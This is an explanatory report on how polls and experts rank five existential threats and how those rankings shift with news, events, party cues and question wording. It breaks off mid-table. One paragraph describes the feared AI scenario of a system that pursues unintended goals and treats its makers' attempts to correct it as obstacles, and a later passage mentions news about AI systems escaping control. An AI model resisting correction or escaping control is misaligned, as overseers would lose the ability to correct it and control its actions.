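# How public, expert and celebrity rankings of existential threats change, and which threats get funded

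## The five threats and what it means to rank them

An existential threat is a danger that could kill every human being or permanently destroy civilisation's prospects. People often count asteroid impacts, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) as existential threats, but they disagree sharply about how to rank them. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 American adults, 55% put nuclear war among the three most likely causes of human extinction and 16% put AI there, the lowest share for any of the five. The philosopher Toby Ord had reached nearly the opposite order in his book *The Precipice* (2020). According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a review of the book, he put the odds of catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

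Part of this gap comes from the questions. The 55% is a share of people, while Ord's 1 in 10 is a probability. Somebody who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity would still not be counted in the 16% if three other dangers seemed likelier to them. The poll question had no time limit, whereas Ord's odds cover a hundred years. The poll question was also about extinction, and Ord was estimating something wider.

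### Extinction and other existential catastrophes

Ord counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: human extinction, a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild civilisation, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Researchers often pair it with "global catastrophic risk", which also includes disasters that kill a large fraction of humanity but leave the rest able to recover.

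Outside that research field, people use the phrase much more loosely. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a catalogue of scholarly work for both terms and found 3,437 documents. They kept 1,105, dropping documents that shared few or no references with the rest and whole clusters on other subjects, including work that used "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness.

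The definition a person has in mind can change how they rank the threats. In the 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the figure for nuclear war was low partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. A person could therefore think nuclear war is the most likely of the five to kill a billion people and still rank it near the bottom for extinction.

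### How each threat could cause catastrophe

A large **asteroid** would kill mostly by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and soot, which would make crops fail around the world. An impact by an object about ten kilometres across is the leading explanation for the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. The asteroid risk is the easiest of the five to calculate, because astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre and can work out their paths decades ahead, and craters on the Moon record how often large rocks arrive. A data scientist's article, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), describes how Jean-Marc Salotti used the lunar record to put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure was 1 in 1 million. These two careful estimates still differ 300-fold, and the crater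 record can't show how many people would survive the darkness.

To cause extinction, a **pandemic** would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached. No natural outbreak on record has come near that worldwide. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Past outbreaks allow rough estimates of the risk from natural disease, but they are a poor guide to pathogens altered in a laboratory. In his talk, Ord singles out research that makes existing pathogens deadlier or more transmissible as a leading source of concern.

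**Climate change** could bring drought, famine, lethal heat and mass migration, and could leave societies weaker when another disaster strikes. Ord breaks the calculation into three steps: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will produce, and how much damage the warming will do. For four decades, scientists could say only that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has now narrowed the likely range for this second step to 2.5–4°C. Nobody has a comparable range for the final step, from warming to the end of a civilisation.

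After a large **nuclear war**, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and starve people far from any explosion, an effect called nuclear winter. Climate models can simulate it, but modelling teams disagree about how much soot would rise and how far it would spread. One team has estimated more than five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, while another expects much milder cooling from a nuclear exchange. The chance of such a war is even harder to estimate, since nuclear-armed states have never fought one.

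The most discussed catastrophe from **AI** begins with a system that is more capable than its makers, pursues goals they did not intend and treats their attempts to correct it as obstacles. People could also use AI to build weapons, or gradually hand over decisions to it until they could no longer take them back. Estimates of AI risk rest on judgement alone because there is no past AI catastrophe to count. The review of Ord's book could not establish whether his 1 in 10 estimate covers only a system that seizes control, or misuse and honest mistakes as well.

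### Five kinds of ranking

The data scientist's article describes two ways a set of probabilities can be good. It can be well calibrated, meaning that things given a 1 in 6 chance happen about one time in six, or it can discriminate well, meaning that likelier things rank above less likely ones, whatever the exact values. Nobody can check the calibration of extinction estimates, since extinction happens at most once. The article therefore suggests treating Ord's figures as relative ranks, but warns that the ranks are also largely subjective.

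Likelihood is also only one thing that people rank. In this report a ranking is any ordering of threats, and five kinds recur.

| Kind of ranking | What it puts in order | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | How concerned people are about each threat | Polls |
| Judged likelihood | The chance that the public or specialists give each threat | Polls, expert surveys, forecasts |
| Priority for action | Which threats people want dealt with first | Polls, public statements |
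| Coverage | How much news each threat gets | Counts of articles and broadcasts |
| Money | How much governments and donors spend on each threat | Budget records |

A threat can reasonably come first on one of these and last on another. Suppose a volcanic eruption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation this century and nobody can do anything about it, while an asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which a space mission would halve. The eruption is ten times as likely, but money spent on it would achieve nothing, whereas the mission would remove a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. The asteroid therefore comes first as a priority for spending and the eruption last. The review of Ord's book makes the same point about the real figures, which mainly measure the size of each risk, not how far extra work would reduce it or how many people already work on it.

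Real voters can also think a threat is likely without making it a priority. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is a harsh reading, because some who thought extinction likely may have doubted that any government could help, or thought the danger too distant to put ahead of immediate concerns like rent.

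### Four theories of attention

Political scientists and communication researchers have four ideas about why public concern over a subject rises or falls. They developed these ideas mostly by studying ordinary politics and disasters much smaller than extinction, so each has to be stretched to fit the five threats.

**Agenda-setting** is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw (1972) named and first tested this idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate, to name the main problems that government should tackle, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis the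 media put on the main issues correlated almost perfectly (0.967) with the emphasis voters put on them. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' lists also followed the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own party, which counts against the rival explanation that people notice only what their own side talks about.

McCombs and Shaw rightly did not take this as proof. They compared one town's voters as a group with its media as a group, over a handful of issues, at a single time. The same figures could arise if editors followed their readers, or if both followed the candidates. The theory does make a testable prediction, that more people should name a threat unprompted after coverage of it grows, not before. It concerns salience, meaning how readily a threat comes to mind, and gives no reason to expect that people will think the threat more probable. McCombs and Shaw quoted the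 political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", but much less so in telling them what to think.

The issue-attention cycle is another reason for attention to fall. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American public concern about a problem usually passes through five stages, even if the problem itself changes little. First, specialists worry for years while the public takes little notice. A dramatic event then causes public alarm and great confidence that a solution is near. People come to see how much the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They then grow discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer problem takes over. In the last stage, the issue lingers, with occasional revivals of interest.

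This final stage matters most for funding. Downs held that the institutions and programmes created at the height of concern almost always outlast it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an American anti-poverty agency that was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue. The theory predicts that concern about a threat will surge and fade with little change in the danger, and that spending will fade less than concern if somebody founded a programme before concern faded. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later test, found that government organisational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern, which fits the theory.

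Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have no lasting excitement of their own. Climate change fits fairly well, since cheap fossil fuel benefits so many people. Asteroids fit badly because they hurt nobody at present, nobody profits from them, and they make exciting films. If Downs is right about which problems go through the cycle, asteroids should behave differently from the other four threats.

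A **focusing event** is a sudden, visible event, such as an impact or an outbreak, that draws attention to a danger. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate a field of policy. They can also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. Birkland's book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and examines why only some disasters change policy. The 1998 article attributes part of the difference to the make-up of the policy community, the people and groups already working on the subject. Attention should therefore jump after an event, and lasting policy should follow more often where an organised group has a proposal ready.

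Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so the focusing event for an existential threat has to be a smaller event or a near miss. Covid was the largest recent candidate. Ord calls it a warning shot, but he judged later spending on defences against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Somebody also has to explain what an event means, and during Covid people offered competing explanations. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes the pandemic as a massive focusing event accompanied by a flood of misinformation and political polarisation.

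**Elite cues** are signals from politicians, experts or celebrities that people use to form their own views. The best-known account, the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argues that people largely draw their opinions from what prominent people say, since few have time to study most public questions. The citizens who follow politics most closely are the likeliest to adopt a view that leaders share, and they also divide most sharply when leaders divide by party. If this is right, a threat should move up or down the rankings after prominent people speak about it, mainly among those who trust the speakers, and a party gap should open wherever party leaders disagree. The August 2025 poll has a pattern of this kind. Democrats and Republicans chose nuclear war about equally often (56% and 55%), but 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans chose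 climate change. The poll cannot show whether voters followed politicians, because politicians also follow their voters.

The theories are hard to tell apart in practice because one event can trigger several of the processes they describe. When a famous scientist warns of a danger, the warning is an elite cue, and the headlines about it are the kind of coverage McCombs and Shaw counted. A rise in public concern the following month would fit both explanations. To separate them, researchers need either an experiment that shows the warning to a random half of a sample or records dated precisely enough to show what changed first.

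## Opinion polls: how the public's order of threats has moved

To show that public opinion has moved, pollsters have to ask the same question again in the same words. The polling company YouGov has done this since 2016 with a list of possible causes of human extinction. American polls about nuclear war go back much further. Most of them leave out the other four threats, but they show how far fear of one danger can rise and fall within a decade.

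### Fear of nuclear war in the 1980s

For a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell gathered 44 questions from 1980 to 1991 in which pollsters asked Americans whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average share who thought so peaked at about 40% in 1982 and was 22.5% in 1991. These averages are rough, because some questions covered the next few years, some the next 15, and some had no time limit. The lowest average, 12.5% in 1986, came from a single survey with two questions, one of them about war with China.

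Gallup's figures show a similar fall. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, and by 1989 only 29% did. Powell links the decline to the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. That is the natural explanation, but people growing used to the danger could also have produced the same figures.

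Polls from 1983 show more closely how single events affected people. Between June 1983 and November 1985, pollsters for *Time* magazine asked people seven times whether the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot, a little or not at all. In June 1983, 51% said "a lot". In late September, three weeks after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner, 59% did. That autumn scientists publicised the theory of nuclear winter, and in November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In December the share was 60%, almost unchanged from September.

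Powell suggests that people were already too worried for the film to make much difference, since 86% had worried at least a little in September. This can only be part of the answer, because 27% worried just "a little" in September and very few of them seem to have moved up to "a lot" by December. The film may have given people a more vivid picture of a danger they already feared without making them worry about it more often.

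All this worry didn't make nuclear war the public's top priority. Powell also compared 69 surveys from 1982 to 1994 that asked people to name the country's main problem, and the economy came ahead of nuclear war every year. A 1981 *Newsweek* poll suggests one reason. Only 18% said they often thought and worried about nuclear war, while 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. Still, the fear may have affected how people lived. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used 1990 telephone surveys and found that the more people feared nuclear war, the less likely they were to save. The fear may not have caused this, since people who are short of money may also be gloomier about the world.

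### YouGov's list since 2016

YouGov shows people a list of about ten possible causes of human extinction and asks them to choose up to three that they think are most likely. The table shows the percentage who chose each of the five threats. The British figures for 2016 come mainly from YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016), and those for January 2022 come from YouGov (2022). The 2023 figures, and the 2016 figure for AI, come from YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence...*. The American figures come from the August 2025 poll and from YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025).

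| Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 2016 | 38 | 31 | 27 | 26 | 5 |
| Britain, January 2022 | 43 | 42 | 30 | 25 | 7 |
| Britain, early 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 61 | 41 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Britain, 2023 | 55 | 38 | 29 | no rise | 17 |
| United States, August 2025 | 55 | 34 | 26 | 22 | 16 |
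| United States, September 2025 | 51 | 35 | 26 | 25 | 12 |

Nuclear war came first, climate change second and pandemics third every time, and only the gaps between them changed. Nuclear war led climate change by seven points in 2016, by one point in January 2022 and by twenty a few weeks later. The order depends on the method, though. When Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name threats without giving them a list, climate change came first with 58% and nuclear war second with 42%.

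These figures are also about how humanity might end, which most people don't expect to see. In January 2022, 9% of Britons thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and 79% thought it unlikely. Almost a quarter thought humans would never die out.

#### The invasion of Ukraine

YouGov had asked its question about a month before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. When it asked again after the invasion, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war had risen by 18 points, and no other cause's share had changed noticeably. Support for government contingency plans for nuclear war had also risen, from 79% to 87%, while support for the other plans had not.

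This is the strongest evidence in the series that an event changed people's minds. The polls were only weeks apart, so there was little time for anything else to intervene, and the change was far bigger than sampling error. It also affected only the threat that the war had made more plausible. People did not have to drop another threat to add nuclear war, because they could choose three causes and chose about two on average (the percentages in the January tables add up to about 200).

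From the issue-attention cycle, we would expect this concern to fade, and at first it did slightly, to 55% in 2023, which was still 12 points higher than before the invasion. But by January 2025 the share had risen again to about two-thirds, according to Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*. Shawcroft is vice chair of the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and so has a reason to emphasise the figure, but YouGov conducted the poll. Field (2025), in *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, lists it as an online poll of 2,225 adults.

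Britons have since become more worried about war in general. In March 2026, 53% told YouGov that a world war was likely within five to ten years, up 12 points from a year earlier (McDonald, 2026, *Majority of Britons believe World War 3 likely to erupt*). Fear of nuclear war was still high in January 2025, nearly three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The war was still going on then, so these polls can't show whether the fear would outlast it.

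#### Covid and climate change

Despite Covid, the share of Britons choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, a difference YouGov describes as within the margin of error. Covid had a much clearer effect on support for government contingency plans for a pandemic, which rose by 11 points to 84%, the highest for any threat on the list.

The two results are compatible, because someone who lived through Covid may have concluded from it both that governments should prepare for the next pandemic and that humanity can survive one. YouGov asked Britons whether the response to the pandemic had changed their confidence that humanity would survive a threat of extinction. Confidence had fallen for 25%, risen for 19% and stayed the same for 45%.

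In 2016, 18% of young people chose a pandemic, compared with 26–32% in the older age groups. In January 2022, 18% of 18–24-year-olds again chose it, compared with 38% of people over 65, who had been in much more danger from the virus. The 2022 figure for young people is uncertain because the sample included only 162 people under 25. A bigger limitation is that comparing 2016 with January 2022 would miss any surge of fear in the spring of 2020 that had faded by the time YouGov asked again.

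The share choosing climate change rose from 31% in 2016 to 42% in January 2022. Young people were the most likely to choose it in both polls, but the share rose among older people too. In 2016, 39% of the young and 26% of the old chose it, and in January 2022, 52% of under-25s and 35% of over-65s did. Here too, with two polls more than five years apart, nobody can tell whether concern climbed steadily or jumped after a particular summer of wildfires or a particular campaign. The share then stayed about the same through the invasion of Ukraine and was 38% in 2023.

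#### How much movement is noise

Between two American polls taken six weeks apart in 2025, the share of people choosing nuclear war fell by four points, while asteroids rose by three and climate change by one, although nothing dramatic had happened to any of the threats. Each poll had a margin of error of nearly four points, so two such polls can differ by five points on a threat that half the public chooses, even if nobody has changed their mind.

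AI's fall from 16% to 12% is on the edge of what chance would produce, and with five threats to compare, one change of that size isn't surprising. People may also have answered the September question differently because YouGov asked it in a survey about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. Changes of three or four points between single polls are therefore weak evidence that opinion has shifted. The 18-point jump after the invasion of Ukraine and the 11-point rise for climate change are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

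### Party differences

Climate change is second on the American list only because the list averages Democrats and Republicans, who rank it very differently. In the August 2025 poll, its figure was 56% among Democrats, 33% among independents and 12% among Republicans. It was level with nuclear war at the top of the Democrats' list and eighth on the Republicans', just below the bees dying out. The parties agreed on nuclear war, and independents were close to both, at 53%.

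The gap on pandemics was smaller but still considerable, with 35% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans choosing them. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose asteroids (25% and 19%) and AI (18% and 12%), although chance could account for much of these differences.

British voters divide over climate change too. In January 2022, 61% of people who had voted Labour in 2019 chose it, compared with 30% of Conservatives. The two groups were again close on nuclear war, at 47% and 44%, and 30% of each chose pandemics. By January 2025, according to Shawcroft, supporters of Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, thought an asteroid strike was a more likely cause of extinction than climate change.

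A virus is equally dangerous in Britain and the United States, so the American party gap on pandemics must have come from something other than the danger itself. This fits the elite-cue theory, since American politicians fought bitterly over Covid along party lines. The comparison can't prove the theory, because the British poll was more than three years earlier and British and American parties attract different kinds of people. In the United States, 49% of people under 30 chose climate change, compared with 26% of those over 65, an age gap that party alone does not explain.

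### The rise of AI

AI has moved further than any other threat relative to where it began. On the British list it rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023, and it was the only cause to rise between the last two polls. The share of Britons who wanted the government to have a contingency plan for AI had already risen from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, the largest increase for any threat. Many people seem to have wanted a plan for AI before they saw it as a leading cause of extinction.

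YouGov linked the 2023 rise to alarming newspaper headlines. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had also let millions of people try a capable chatbot, and some researchers and company bosses were publicly warning about extinction. These all happened within a few months, so two polls taken 15 months apart can't separate their effects.

#### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to raise public awareness of AI risk, uses an open question to ask people in the United States which three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as naming AI, but "technology" does not. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

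Each survey had about 300 participants, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference between two of them. The step from 12% to 15% is therefore weak evidence of a change, but the rise from 15% to 34% in just over two years is much too large to be chance. The organisation guesses that faster progress in AI and a summer of heavy news coverage about AI systems escaping control caused the latest increase.

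The trend in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys is more reliable than the percentages themselves. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they probably know more about AI than most Americans. People generally name a threat less often when they have to think of it themselves than when they can choose it from a list. In Britain, 9% named AI in Rethink Priorities' open question in 2024, whereas 17% had chosen it from YouGov's list in 2023. Yet 24% named AI in the Observatory's open question in December 2025, twice the 12% who had chosen it from YouGov's American list three months earlier. The Observatory cautions that the 34% means little alone, and that some participants gave careless or contradictory answers.

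#### Worry about AI

Concern about AI fell by about ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while the share of people naming AI unprompted was flat or rising slightly. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...*, 2023). The share was 43% of 1,989 adults that November and, according to the trade site MarketingProfs, 36% in late 2024. Agenda-setting theory allows for concern to fall while unprompted mentions hold steady or rise, since it is about how salient an issue is rather than how much it alarms people.

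The threats also rank in a different order when polls ask people how worried they are instead of asking them to choose from a list. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 37% about an asteroid. AI ranked above asteroids in this poll but below them in the 2025 polls, perhaps because people could choose only three threats from the list.

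By September 2026, concern about AI had risen again among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Most of the increase among liberals probably came after late 2024, since only 36% of all Americans were concerned then.

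YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The parties already differed in March 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about the broader possibility that "a technology" would end the human race.

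This is quite different from the climate gap, since in 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned about AI than liberals. It could also help explain the August 2025 list. Democrats may have worried about AI as much as Republicans did but used their choices on nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

The elite-cue theory offers one explanation for the new gap. President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and conservatives' concern has stayed where it was. But liberals could have turned against AI for reasons largely unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or distrust of technology companies. YouGov also surveys a new sample each time, so a steady 44% or 45% among conservatives could hide people who became worried and stopped calling themselves conservative, or equal numbers changing their minds in each direction. Only interviews with the same people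 over several years could show who had changed.

#### The polls of September 2026

Three more American polls came out in September 2026, soon after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. That total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Trump.

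Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Together, that 73% is higher than *Politico*'s 63%, but it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen than to call it a moderate risk. For the same reason, the 73% doesn't show that worry has grown by 27 points since YouGov found 46% in April 2023. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, barely changed from when Quinnipiac asked the same question in March 2026.

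More people wanted AI companies to slow down or stop than to carry on as before. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% favoured slowing development and 30% favoured stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the *Politico* poll, which offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

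People can distrust the heads of AI companies and still think their warnings are sincere. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that leaders who warned AI could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

The danger people have in mind can change even when pollsters keep the wording the same. YouGov's list has included "robots/artificial intelligence" since 2016, when few people had used anything like a modern chatbot, and many who chose it may have been thinking of robots in films. In the Quinnipiac poll ten years later, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the movement in AI's ranking may therefore come from people picturing a different danger when they choose it.

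## Question wording: why polls of the same public give different orders

Nuclear war has come first every time YouGov has shown people its list of threats, but climate change can overtake it when people have to think of the threats themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities gave 1,452 British adults three empty boxes and asked them to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In results weighted to match the adult population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI.

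People gave more answers in the boxes than on the list, so most threats should score higher in the boxes. About nine in ten participants named three different threats, while people shown YouGov's list in 2023 chose about two on average. Climate change (58% against 38%) and pandemics (37% against 29%) did score higher, but nuclear war scored lower (42% against 55%).

Climate change probably beat nuclear war in Rethink Priorities' open question mainly because the researchers counted wars in two groups. A language model sorted the answers into categories, which the researchers then checked by hand, and an answer such as "world war" went into a different category from "nuclear war". When Rethink Priorities combined the two, 75% of people had named some kind of war, and 65% had named climate change or another environmental problem. So about a third of people named war without mentioning weapons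 of mass destruction. The only war on YouGov's list is a nuclear one, and most of these people would probably have ticked it.

Sorting can't explain why AI scored 9% in the boxes and 17% on the list, even though people could give more answers in the boxes. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and that others may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. The 100-year limit, which YouGov's question doesn't have, could also have led people who expect dangerous AI only in the distant future to leave it out.

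The number of threats people can choose also affects the order. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, asteroids, pandemics (8%) and AI (4%). Pandemics usually come third when people can choose three threats. Many people seem to consider a pandemic the second or third most likely cause, which a single-answer question doesn't record.

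### Worry and likelihood

Between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely each of nine possible causes of human extinction was and how concerned they were about it. Nuclear weapons and world war ranked highest on both measures. An act of God ranked third for likelihood, with 62% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but sixth for concern, with 42% at least somewhat concerned.

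People who expect God to end the world don't necessarily dread it. When YouGov's September 2025 poll about the Rapture asked how thinking about the end of the world made people feel, 17% said scared, 9% excited, 22% both equally and 52% neither.

AI moved the other way, from fifth by worry (46%) to seventh by likelihood (44%). More people worried about AI than about asteroids, but more people thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity. YouGov's usual list question is also about likelihood, which may partly explain why asteroids ranked above AI in its 2025 polls.

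"Concerned" is also vague. Rethink Priorities pointed out that it could mean a person thinks extinction is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. To measure anxiety more directly, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Someone can therefore tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI ending the human race but rarely worry about it in daily life.

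### How YouGov changed its AI question

YouGov (2023) first asked about AI and extinction on 3 April, in a three-question survey. The first question was about whether AI would become more intelligent than people. The second was about an open letter in which technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development, and it quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. Critics on social media and in the press objected that the earlier questions could have alarmed respondents, and that the last one seemed to assume AI could cause extinction.

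For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the question about the pause to after the extinction questions. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end at all, and listed AI with eight other possible causes. It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who thought it impossible.

The two polls gave almost the same result, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned in the first, and 18% and 28% in the second. The simplest explanation is that the earlier questions had not swayed many people. But the changes could also have cancelled each other out, because removing the pause letter might reduce worry while opening with questions about the end of humanity might increase it. YouGov made all the changes at once, so nobody can separate their effects.

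Both polls also named a possible cause of human extinction, which may matter more than the order of the questions. In the second poll, before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should be concerned that humanity will end.

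YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it. The chance that a nuclear war ends humanity can never be greater than the chance that humanity ends by any cause. Worry isn't a probability, so the rule applies only loosely, and a war is easier to picture than an unexplained end. Question order may also have contributed, because people had already been thinking about extinction when they reached the named threats. Either way, people will probably express more worry when a poll names a specific danger.

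#### The pause letter

YouGov ran a cleaner test of wording on the pause itself by randomly giving each person one of three versions of the question. Support for a six-month pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments for either side, and 61% with the original wording, which cited the letter and its signatories' fears. It was 60% when the question also included the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with enormous benefits. Only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could account for all the differences.

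Support for a pause was 69% with the original wording on 3 April, eight points higher than with the same wording in the second poll. YouGov noted that the first poll came soon after the letter. Support was lower still, at 51%, when Rethink Priorities told people only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support varied, but in every version far more people supported a pause than opposed it. Asking how likely a threat was, instead of how worried people were about it, moved an act of God three places in the ranking.

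### Time limits and percentages

Answers about likelihood depend heavily on the period people have in mind. YouGov set no time limit in its question, and 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. In the same month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% thought this was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years.

The answers also depend on whether people reply in words or numbers. In a survey of 2,407 Americans that June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. On the verbal scale it had used in April, an estimated 66% had said "not at all likely". Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly choose "not at all likely", and the later deadline in the June question would also have raised some estimates.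 A journalist could truthfully report from the June survey either that the average American puts the risk at about one in four or that the most common estimate is about one in a hundred.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, called such results "striking but misleading". Another survey had found a median of 1%. The review argued that the public's real estimate must be much lower than 15%, because people see several other threats as bigger. This assumes that people keep their estimates consistent with one another, but answers to YouGov's April poll suggest that many don't.

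### Belief and priority

In the mid-2026 poll by *The Argument*, an American magazine, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who made AI a priority didn't think extinction was likely, and were presumably worried about something else, possibly jobs. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

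Jain and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans.

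The form of the question is another reason for the gap. Voters can call any number of dangers likely but can name only two top issues, so those who think AI is dangerous may still name other things they care about more. Nuclear war likewise ranked below the economy every year in the 1980s. A low place on a list of issues is therefore weak evidence that people don't believe in a threat.

### Danger and government action

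In January 2022, YouGov asked Britons which threats the government should have contingency plans for and which were the most likely causes of extinction. The table shows the percentage choosing each threat.

| Threat | Among the likeliest causes | Government should plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 43 | 79 |
| Climate change | 42 | 81 |
| Pandemic | 30 | 84 |
| Asteroid | 25 | 57 |
| Bees dying out | 16 | 72 |
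| AI | 7 | 43 |

Pandemics went from third to first, and the bees overtook asteroids. Supporting a plan required nothing of respondents, and they could support one for every threat, so the second column is closer to a measure of what they think is worth preparing for than of what they fear most.

Asteroids do much better when Americans consider the work of NASA, the American space agency. In 2018 and 2023, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked people to rate nine possible goals for the agency. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the share who made each one a top priority was:

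| Goal for NASA | 2018 | 2023 |
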